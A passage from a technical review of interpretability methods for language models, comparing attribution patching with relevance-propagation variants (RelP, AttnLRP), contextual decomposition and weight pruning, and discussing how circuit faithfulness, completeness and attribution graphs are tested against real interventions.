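$$\Big(\sum_i a_i u_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}\Big(\sum_j b_j v_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\;u_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j,$$

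plus similar terms for biases and reconstruction errors. $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Each term belongs to a pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. AttnLRP would divide the same product into equal halves, one for each side, and lose the information about which features matched.

For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried the name forward did so because they matched on features for any name and, more specifically, for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from matching on the "name of aunt or uncle" features, Haiku predicted common aunts' names instead. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads matched on features that mark an answer as correct. The original graph had shown only that the letter B led to the answer "B".

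A researcher also needs to know which heads an edge runs through. Between distant layers, the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially, so Kamath and colleagues put nodes at every layer, using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Every edge then crosses only one layer, and the part that a head $h$ contributes is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\,p_h,$$

where $p_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions and $O_h$ and $V_h$ are its output and value matrices. But without transcoders, the edges pass through the real MLP layers, and Kamath and colleagues have to use gradients there. They concede that these edges are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt in question. To explain attention, they gave up the exact linearity that set attribution graphs apart from earlier gradient scores.

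Their method also stops before the softmax. It explains why a position got a high score, but a head attends to that position only if the others score lower. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for the competing positions, including negative ones, but must search them by hand for the ones that mattered. AttnLRP propagates relevance through the softmax, but its rule gives almost no relevance to the scores of a head that puts nearly all its attention on one position.

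## What happens when relevance propagation is used to find circuits?

Attribution patching and LRP both run a backward pass and multiply the result by activations, so it is easy to put LRP's backward pass into attribution patching and compare the estimates with real patches. In February 2025, Arras and colleagues suggested that LRP might be better than gradients at locating components, since they had found it better at picking out the words behind a prediction. Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, Oliver Eberle and colleagues tested this later that year in *RelP*. Rezaei Jafari and Eberle work at the Technical University of Berlin, where much of the research on LRP took place, and Nanda was a co-author.

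### A new backward pass in the old formula

In LRP, a unit's relevance is its activation $a$ times a coefficient $\rho$ that comes from the backward pass. Relevance patching, or RelP, multiplies the same coefficient by the change in activation:

$$\text{attribution patching: } (a'-a)\cdot\nabla m(a), \qquad \text{RelP: } (a'-a)\cdot\rho.$$

Both take two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair.

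In a ReLU network with LRP's basic rule, $\rho$ is the gradient, so RelP and attribution patching are the same method. They make the same error for $x_1$ in the small network from the earlier sections. Any advantage of RelP has to come from rules that make $\rho$ differ from the gradient.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used few such rules. They held the normalization denominators constant and applied the identity rule to activation functions. In Qwen2 and Gemma 2, whose MLP layers multiply two activations, they also halved the gradient at each multiplication. They describe the rule that freezes attention weights but didn't use it, so the ordinary gradient passes through attention. In GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP is therefore attribution patching with two changes. Nanda had already suggested one of them, holding the denominator constant, for the residual stream.

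### Agreement with real patches

The main experiment used indirect object identification. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 prompt pairs from three nearly identical templates, with the two names swapped in the counterfactual prompt. They measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the real effects of overwriting original values on the logit difference. A correlation of 1 is perfect. In each cell of the table, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP, both rounded to two decimals:

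| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
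| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where it did slightly worse. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains for attention outputs were mostly small because attribution patching was already accurate for them in six of the eight models. RelP was least accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. It did much better on the smaller Qwen2 model with the same rules, so size may be the problem, but two models aren't enough to tell.

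A few large values can dominate a correlation, which can exaggerate the difference between the methods. Nanda had found attribution patching accurate for every MLP layer of GPT-2 Small except the first. Bad estimates in that layer could be the main reason the correlation is only 0.20, and RelP's estimates there are visibly better. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so estimates twice as large as the real effects, like those Syed and colleagues found for edges, could still have a correlation of 1.

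### Where the improvement comes from

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the rules one at a time, so their results can't show how much each one contributed. But simple examples show when each rule should help.

Kramár and colleagues had worked out that holding the denominator constant helps when a patch turns the residual vector by a large angle. But an estimate made this way can miss part of a real patch's effect. Edin and colleagues point out that ablating a component often shortens the residual vector, so normalization amplifies the other components, which partly makes up for the loss.

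The identity rule replaces an activation function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. Suppose a patch moves the input of a GELU from −1 to 2. The output rises by 2.11. The slope at −1 is −0.08, so attribution patching estimates a fall of 0.25. The ratio is 0.16, so RelP estimates a rise of 0.48, which is much too small but has the right sign. The GELU's slope is negative for all inputs below about −0.75, while its ratio is never negative. The slope is more accurate for a smaller change from 2 to 1, where the output falls by 1.11 and the estimated falls are 1.09 from the slope and 0.98 from the ratio.

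Halving at a multiplication has a similar trade-off. In the earlier example with the factors $4x$ and $5x$, halving was exact when $x$ went from 3 to 0. If $x$ goes only from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, while the gradient predicts 120 and the half rule predicts 60. In this example, the half rule is more accurate only if the counterfactual value of $x$ is less than half the original.

The ratio and the half rule are exact when the input goes to zero, because LRP's rules divide up an output measured from zero. RelP applies them to a counterfactual value that is usually not zero. LRP's conservation property therefore doesn't carry over to RelP, and the scores in a layer may not add up to the difference between the two runs. DeepLIFT avoids this mismatch by computing its multipliers from both runs.

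### Circuits of features and neurons

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also repeated the subject-verb agreement experiment of Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M, using RelP in place of ten-step integrated gradients. They used 300 sentences to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. With sparse-autoencoder features as nodes, the two methods produced about equally faithful circuits. RelP's circuits were more faithful with neurons as nodes, and also with features when the error terms for attention and MLP layers were removed. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs ten. But the experiment didn't include plain attribution patching, which Marks and colleagues had found accurate for most features in this six-layer model, so the LRP rules may not have been necessary.

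Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce tested RelP on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They had developed the method at the same time as the Berlin group and adopted that group's name for it. Their version also holds attention weights constant.

They wanted to know whether circuits of plain neurons could be as small as circuits of learned features. On four kinds of subject-verb sentence, RelP found circuits of about 200 neurons that preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits found with ten-step integrated gradients had to be larger. RelP did better in almost every setting they tried, though not for autoencoder features of the residual stream.

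The choice of what to count as a neuron had an even larger effect on circuit size. Earlier comparisons, including that of Marks and colleagues, used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, just after the nonlinear function, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller even with integrated gradients. The earlier finding that neuron circuits need many more nodes than feature circuits was therefore due in large part to treating output entries as neurons.

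Arora and colleagues connected the neurons by multiplying the activation of a source neuron by the gradient of a target neuron, with stop-gradients on the MLP layers in between. Attribution graphs compute edges the same way, but between transcoder features instead of neurons. They then divided each edge by the target's activation and multiplied it by the target's own score, as LRP's basic rule does. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they kept over 80% of the behaviour with about 100,000 edges. Edges chosen by integrated gradients did worse, as did RelP edges without the stop-gradients.

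Arora and colleagues also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that researchers at Anthropic had studied with attribution graphs. RelP found 257 important neurons. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups in Anthropic's graph. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, Llama named the capitals of other states. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". They chose the neurons by hand and set the strength separately for each group, so the circuit may look simpler than the model's actual computation. Still, they found it without training a transcoder.

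RelP has no clear advantage over plain edge attribution patching on the MIB benchmark, where the components are whole attention heads and MLP layers. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method there, but their own figures for Llama 3.1 show a tie. The table gives the circuit-model distance, for which lower is better:

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG, path in the embeddings | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
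| Indirect object identification | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Science, easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Science, hard | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The RelP column shows results for the best of several variants, which slightly favors RelP. Arora and colleagues also left out the circuit performance ratio, the measure on which integrated gradients had improved most over EAP.

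Later researchers have mostly used RelP as a first step. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes RelP as a "hypothesis generator" for neurons that may have a causal role. The paper uses the zero-baseline version, which needs no counterfactual prompt, and then links the neurons to attention heads with a form of patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses RelP in the restoring direction, with the backward pass on the counterfactual run.

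### Pruning a model down to one task

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues applied LRP to individual weights. LRP's basic rule already computes how much relevance passes along each connection. They averaged these amounts over many examples of a task and deleted the weights with the lowest averages. The resulting circuit is a set of weights that stays the same for every prompt, whereas most circuits describe how activations flow on particular prompts.

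They tested the method on indirect object identification with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, using six sets of 128 sentences. They compared LRP with gradients, neuron activations, and Wanda, a pruning method that combines the size of a weight with the activations it receives. With each method at its best settings, they could delete the most weights using LRP before accuracy dropped. OPT uses ReLU activations, for which the identity rule and the gradient agree, so LRP's advantage over gradients can't come from its rule for activation functions.

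LRP was less useful for general compression. When Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues deleted half of the weights in Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on a range of tasks fell from 59.7% to 54.7% with LRP and to 55.9% with Wanda. This fits their explanation that Wanda finds weights that matter little for any output, while LRP finds the weights behind a particular output.

They then used the scores to remove unwanted behaviour. They computed relevance on 93 prompts that led OPT to produce very toxic text and on 128 samples of ordinary web text, then looked for neurons that mattered for the first set but not the second. Removing 100 of these neurons, about 0.3% of the total, made the responses noticeably less toxic on average without worsening the model's predictions of ordinary text. Deleting about 7,000 weights, or 0.03%, similarly reduced repetitive output.

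Without a counterfactual prompt, these circuits also include the parts that detect that a name should come next. Accuracy after pruning doesn't distinguish these from the parts that determine which name it is, since the model needs both to answer.

### Decomposing the forward pass

Another way to use propagation rules is to split the activations on the way forward. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, extended a method that Murdoch and colleagues had introduced for LSTMs in 2018. It writes every activation as a sum $\beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ is the part that comes from a chosen source and $\gamma$ is the rest. The search for a circuit works like this:

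1. Pick an attention head. Set $\beta$ to the difference between its output and its average output, and set $\gamma$ to the average.
2. Pass both parts through the later layers. A linear layer acts on each part separately and divides its bias between them in proportion to their sizes. At a multiplication, only the product of the two $\beta$ parts counts as $\beta$.
3. Score the head by the $\beta$ that reaches the output.
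4. Keep the highest-scoring heads and make them the new targets. Score earlier heads by the size of the $\beta$ that reaches these targets relative to $\gamma$.
5. Delete heads that the circuit doesn't need, and repeat until it performs about as well as the full model.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification, greater-than and the docstring task. They treated the hand-found circuits as correct, and the method identified heads with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.97. EAP was about as fast but slightly less accurate on two of the tasks, while ACDC often took hours. The method was especially good at finding backup heads and heads that make the correct answer less likely. But the hand-found circuits were more faithful than the method's circuits of the same size, and the tests covered only attention heads.

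Hsu and colleagues say that their equations involve no approximation, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ do always add up to the real activation. But like LRP, the method has to choose how to divide that total, and $\beta$ isn't always the effect of removing the source. Suppose there are 14 positions, and a later head puts 0.9 of its attention on the one where the source wrote. Suppose also that the source affects nothing at the position the head is attending from. The $\beta$ part of every attention score is then zero, and a softmax over these zeros gives each position a weight of 1/14. The equations therefore pass on only 7% of the source's contribution as $\beta$, although the head really passes on 90%.

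### Choosing the rules by hand

Attribution patching works on any differentiable network, but RelP needs a rule for each type of layer, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Researchers already disagree about which rule to use for attention. The Berlin group used the ordinary gradient, Arora and colleagues froze the attention weights, and *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) applied the half rule. These choices give different scores for the same model and prompt.

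In RelP's defence, most current language models consist of the same few operations, so a set of rules for one model usually works on the next without changes. Integrated gradients also involves choices, such as the baseline, the path and the number of steps. Researchers can also run some real patches to see which rules best predict their effects. This check is the most convincing defence, but it has to be repeated for each model family, because Arras and colleagues found that freezing attention was better in GPT-2 and worse in Llama. Zhang and Wang credit RelP with finding more faithful circuits, but they complain that earlier work gives no general account of when an estimate is reliable. RelP alone has no equivalent of their warning score.

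### Different scores for the same function

A more basic objection is that LRP can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, using rearranged ReLUs as an example, and called the missing property implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the half rule has the same problem.

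Their example is $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. One network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. The half rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, whose share is then split equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, 6 each. A second network multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, so $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
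| Half rule, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half rule, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Fall in output when set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the same example, a patch that changes $x_1$ from 2 to 1 lowers the output by 12 in both networks. Attribution patching estimates this exactly because the output is linear in $x_1$. RelP with the half rule estimates a fall of 3 in the first network and 6 in the second. Halving corrects for two factors that change together, so it is wrong when only one changes.

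You et al. also tried this on trained networks. They built two small image classifiers with the same weights and no softmax in their attention layers, so the order of multiplication doesn't affect the output. One multiplied queries by keys first, and the other multiplied keys by values first. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while the scores from integrated gradients were identical. The integrated gradients scores were still inaccurate. They had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel, and AttnLRP's correlations with that effect were close to zero.

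The two networks have different internal units, so good descriptions of how they compute their outputs should differ. Circuit researchers want such descriptions, and might argue that their scores should therefore depend on the implementation. But patching $x_1$ has the same effect in both networks, so an estimate of that effect shouldn't depend on the order of multiplication. Researchers could agree on a standard order, much as LRP users merge batch normalization into neighbouring layers before explaining an image network, but this would make the scores consistent without making them correct.

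A better defence is that the choice rarely arises in a standard transformer. In attention, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped. RelP's original experiments didn't use the half rule in attention, and Arora and colleagues avoided it there by freezing the attention weights. Both groups still used it in gated MLP layers, where the gate's activation function adds a third factor.

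Results from You and colleagues on a real transformer favour freezing the attention weights. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and compared each word's score with the effect of removing it. On SST, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for LRP with constant attention weights. On the longer reviews in IMDB, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Freezing helped most in the middle and later layers. These are scores for input words in a single model, so they don't show which rule is best for components, and even 0.52 is far below most of RelP's correlations with real patches.

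## What does circuit research test that attribution research did not?

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared their scores with the effects of real patches, and You and colleagues compared LRP scores with the effects of removing words. Both groups used interventions to judge which scores were right. Tests of this kind are the best argument that circuit research is more than attribution under new names. When a score estimates the effect of a patch, researchers can measure its error. They can disable everything outside a circuit to see whether the circuit fails, and they can use a graph of learned features to predict the results of new experiments. Attribution researchers had some but not all of these tests by 2020.

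### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues checked their heat maps in 2015 with a test called pixel flipping. They ranked the pixels of a handwritten digit by relevance, inverted them one at a time from the top of the list, and watched the classifier's score. The faster the score falls, the better the ranking. In 2017 Wojciech Samek and colleagues extended the test to photographs, replacing small squares with random values and averaging the fall in the class score $f$ over $L$ replacements:

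$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. The test is useful because nobody has to know in advance which pixels the network ought to have used.

However, pixel flipping only uses the order of the scores. In the small ReLU network from the earlier sections, all four LRP rules rank $x_1$ above $x_2$, so the output falls from 5 to 1 and then to 0 for every rule. The curves are identical even though the rules differ on whether $x_2$ helps or hurts. Pixel flipping also can't separate the effect of removing evidence from the effect of making the image unusual, since a photograph full of random squares is unlike anything in the training data.

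Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check, described in *Robust Explainability* (2021). They replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers and compared the heat maps from before and after. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. This check can only expose bad methods, because a map may change completely and still be wrong both times.

### Measuring the error of an attribution

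Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned deletion into a measure of error. The researcher chooses a distribution of changes $I$ to subtract from the input $x$. An explanation $\phi$, which gives a rate for each input as a gradient does, predicts that the output will fall by $I\cdot\phi$. Infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction:

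$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Unlike pixel flipping, infidelity depends on the size and sign of every score, and it is zero for a perfect explanation. It generalizes Ancona and colleagues' test on groups of inputs.

The best explanation depends on how the inputs are changed. For the small network at (2, 1), the table compares the actual fall in output with the falls predicted from two sets of scores. In the last column, each input's score is the effect of deleting that input alone.

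| Inputs set to zero | Real fall | Gradient times input | Single-deletion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Single-deletion scores have no error if the researcher deletes one input at a time, and gradient times input has no error if the researcher deletes both together. Yeh and colleagues proved general versions of these results. If the only change tested is replacing the input with one fixed baseline, any method whose scores add up to the difference in output has no error, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. For tiny changes to single inputs, the plain gradient is best. The changes must also suit the data. Deleting scattered pixels from a photograph removes little information, because the neighbouring pixels carry most of it, so Yeh and colleagues also deleted whole squares.

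The infidelity formula applies directly to circuits. If $x$ is an activation, $I$ is its original value minus its counterfactual value, and $\phi$ is the gradient, then infidelity is exactly the mean squared error of attribution patching. Attribution researchers had therefore published the error measure, in general form, about three years before Nanda derived the estimate. Pruning researchers had compared first-order estimates with real removals even earlier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes infidelity as a standard metric, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still analyses it as a faithfulness measure.

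What circuit researchers changed was the status of a mismatch, which always counts against attribution patching because the method exists to predict the patch.

That target still depends on the choice of replacement value. *FlyHack* (2026) tested integrated gradients and edge attribution patching on models of a fly's visual system, wired according to a map of real neurons, in which every connection could be ablated separately. The replacement value was zero, an average or a counterfactual value. Both methods ranked the important connections highly whichever value they used, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the replacement they were built for. With averages as the replacement, however, integrated gradients left 127 of the 400 most important connections outside its own top 40 for the relevant model and behaviour, and edge attribution patching left out 72. About half of the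 missed connections were inhibitory.

### Testing a whole circuit

A score describes one component, while a circuit is a claim about many components together. Researchers test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing what remains with the full model. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of the logit difference that survives:

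$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}}\times 100\%,$$

where $M$ stands for the full model's logits and $F$ for the logits after the ablation.

A faithful circuit can still omit parts that the model uses. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce a logit difference of 3. A circuit with just one of them is 100% faithful. But if we remove that head from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit's logit difference drops to 0 and the model's stays at 3. Wang and colleagues called a circuit $C$ complete if no such gap appears for any set $K$ of its components, that is, if

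$$\big|D(C\setminus K) - D(M\setminus K)\big|$$

is small for every $K\subseteq C$, where $D$ is the average logit difference. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so they could only sample them and search for bad ones. The search did find sets with large gaps. Marks and colleagues used a simpler version of completeness, in which they ablated the circuit itself and checked that the rest of the model could no longer do the task.

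Neither formula specifies how to remove a component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including whether to ablate components or connections, which value to substitute, and at which token positions. They found that no two of the seven published studies they compared had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87%, using average activations as the replacement and treating each token position separately. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score considerably, while using activations from individual counterfactual prompts or ablating at every position lowered it. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections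 at particular positions, and the test that most closely matches this description gave a median well above 100%.

Even the order of averaging affects a circuit's faithfulness score. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging the logit differences first gives a faithfulness of 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even though its logit difference is far too large on some prompts and far too small on others.

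Miller and colleagues also found that knowing the program a transformer implements isn't enough to determine its correct circuit, because the circuit also depends on the ablation. They re-examined the transformers compiled from known programs, on which Conmy and colleagues' ACDC had found the correct circuit only when it replaced activations with zeros. One of these models computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head has a connection to the input that supplies only the positions of the tokens. Those positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in activations from another prompt does no damage and the connection isn't needed. Replacing the activations with zeros erases the positions, which makes the connection necessary. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit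 that is correct for swapped activations, ACDC recovered it perfectly, and so did an edge version of the first-order pruning score.

The table above shows the same dependence, with the best attribution changing according to which inputs were deleted. Yeh and colleagues had made this dependence explicit by including the distribution of input changes in the definition of infidelity.

Leino and colleagues had already kept some units of a network and removed the rest, and Kaiji Lu and colleagues had done the same with paths. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion is more demanding than either test, because the circuit must also match the model after more parts are removed from both.

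### Do attribution graphs predict interventions?

An attribution graph is exact for a linearized copy of the model, but it may describe the model itself less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in the graph and recording how the features downstream changed. The rank correlation between these changes and each feature's influence in the graph, summed over all routes, was 0.72.

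That is good evidence that the graphs reflect something real, but the test was lenient in two ways. It compared absolute values, so it couldn't detect an effect with the wrong sign. Ameisen and colleagues also held the attention patterns fixed during the ablations, so the test couldn't detect errors caused by changes in where the model attends.

They also concede that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed". Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B and that B excites C. With attention frozen, the effect of A on B depends only on the fixed weights that Ameisen and colleagues used to compute the edge. Suppressing A will therefore lower B almost automatically, so the informative result is whether C also falls.

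Such knock-on effects are harder to predict across many layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the real model and in the linearized copy, with the copy's features free to respond, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The copy predicted the sizes of the changes less accurately than their directions, perhaps because it holds the normalization denominators constant.

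Ameisen and colleagues' experiment on 36 + 59 is an example of testing a prediction from a graph. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate routes for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The separation into routes held up better in this experiment than the account of what each route does. The interventions were also strong, since they set features to the negative of their normal value rather than to zero.

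Newer tests have used more interventions and other kinds of model. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to FLUX.1, an image generator, and tests all 870 ordered pairs among 30 features in each graph. It ablates features in the original model because ablations in the linearized copy would agree with the graph by definition. The agreement between graphs and ablations was comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found in a similar test.

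*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 36,000 interventions on graphs of whole conversations, testing the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. The sign of the edge matched the sign of the effect almost every time, and in at least 95% of cases in every graph. This partly fills a gap left by Ameisen and colleagues, whose test did not compare signs. The correlation between edge size and effect size fell as conversations got longer, which fits the view that a first-order estimate omits more in a longer computation. Testing only the strongest edges can't reveal important connections that have weak edges.

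A high correlation doesn't require learned features. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) computes interaction scores between ordinary components of Pythia models. To test a score, it subtracts one component's output from the input to either later attention layers or later MLP layers, and measures how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the scores and this loss in performance, within layers, was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP layers. The test measures effects on the model's predictions, not on other features, so it doesn't show that this method is better than attribution graphs.

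Causal graphs over learned features also predate circuit research on language models. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, trained autoencoders on three or four layers of an image network, with a penalty that favoured sparse features. They then intervened on the features and fitted a causal graph to the results. They wanted this graph because, in their view, users couldn't learn from LRP and similar methods what would happen if something in the network changed.

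Harradon and colleagues built their graph from the interventions, so it summarizes experiments they had already done. Ameisen and colleagues computed their graph from gradients, then used interventions to check it. Those interventions could therefore show that the graph was wrong, at least about anything beyond direct edges.

### Causal readings of attribution

Some attribution researchers had already described their scores as causal effects. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) treat a network as a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine the effect of setting a variable to a new value. They define the individual causal effect as the change in output when input $x_i$ is set to $\alpha$ for one example. They regard gradient and deletion scores as special cases of this effect, with the gradient as the limit for a tiny change. Attribution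 patching also fits this description, with the counterfactual value as $\alpha$ and a hidden activation in place of $x_i$.

They preferred an average effect, however:

$$\mathrm{ACE}(x_i=\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[y\mid do(x_i=\alpha)\big] - \text{baseline},$$

where $do$ marks an intervention and the average runs over the other inputs. To see why, take $y = ab$ with a baseline of (2, 2). Integrated gradients gives $a$ a score of 3.5 for the input (3, 5) and 51 for (3, 100), although $a$ is 3 both times. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading. For a circuit researcher it would be a reasonable answer, because changing $a$ from 3 to 2 lowers the output by 5 in one case and by 100 in the other. An average over all values of $b$ would hide what happened in a particular run.

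They expanded the network around the average input to compute the average effect quickly. The first-order terms cancel there, so the correction combines the second derivatives with the covariance of the other inputs. Seven years later, Zhang and Wang used second derivatives to correct attribution patching, although the two corrections estimate different quantities.

Their method does not measure what components do, because it eliminates the hidden units from the equations before computing any effects. A follow-up, *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023), splits an input's effect into direct and indirect parts, but the indirect part runs through other inputs. For instance, someone's age might affect a prediction through their income. In circuit research, an indirect effect runs through later parts of the network.

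*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) brings both traditions into one theory. In this theory, a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a network when intervening on the model has the same result as the matching intervention on the network. Activation patching is the basic intervention. Integrated gradients with a counterfactual baseline can also compute the effect of a patch, because the scores add up to the effect of patching all the activations together, though Geiger and colleagues note that this would be inefficient.

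Causal abstraction also covers methods that ignore the inside of the network. LIME, a popular attribution method, fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs similar to the one being explained. In Geiger and colleagues' terms, it compares two causal models that each have only an input and an output. Two methods can therefore both be special cases of causal abstraction, and this is only weak evidence that they are alike. The important difference is which variables the simple model contains.

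Circuits add one variable, which records whether the connections outside the circuit are intact. Researchers can use it to test whether the circuit can produce the behaviour, but to test what a part of the circuit represents, they need a simple model whose variables have a meaning. Geiger and colleagues describe a task with four shapes, where the answer is "true" if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. The input triangle, triangle, triangle, square has the answer "false". If a group of neurons encodes whether the first pair matches, patching in its value from an input that starts with two different shapes must change the answer to "true". Geiger and colleagues confirmed all such predictions for a network whose weights they had set by hand. In a trained network, the variable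 may be spread across many neurons, so researchers first have to learn where it is encoded.

Pixel flipping and infidelity can't test the claim that these neurons encode whether two shapes match, because both measure how much something matters, not what it represents. Tests of what neurons represent are, along with completeness and the checks on knock-on effects in feature graphs, the clearest cases of tests with no close precedent in attribution research. Gradient scores don't provide such a test either. An attribution patching score would estimate how much patching the neurons changes the output, but someone would still have to propose what they encode.

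## Who cited whom, and what did the gaps cost?

By early 2022, LRP researchers had published rules that improve gradient scores in transformers, and circuit researchers could check an internal unit's score by patching the unit. Nobody combined the two until RelP in 2025. Reference lists help explain why it took so long, and the dates of the main papers limit how much harm the delay can have done.

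### Four papers on attribution patching

This hand count covers the paper that introduced attribution patching and three early refinements of it. The last column refers to pruning papers that use a first-order estimate.

| Paper | LRP or deep Taylor | Integrated gradients | Gradient-based pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | no | yes | no |
| Syed and colleagues | no | no | yes |
| Kramár and colleagues | no | no | yes |
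| Hanna and colleagues | no | yes | no |

None of the four papers cites LRP or deep Taylor decomposition. Each cites only one of the other two literatures, so a reader of any one paper would learn of at most half the earlier work on gradient scores.

Four papers are too few to show how circuit researchers cite in general, and these four come from one small circle of people. Nanda wrote the first and co-wrote the third, and the other two acknowledge his advice.

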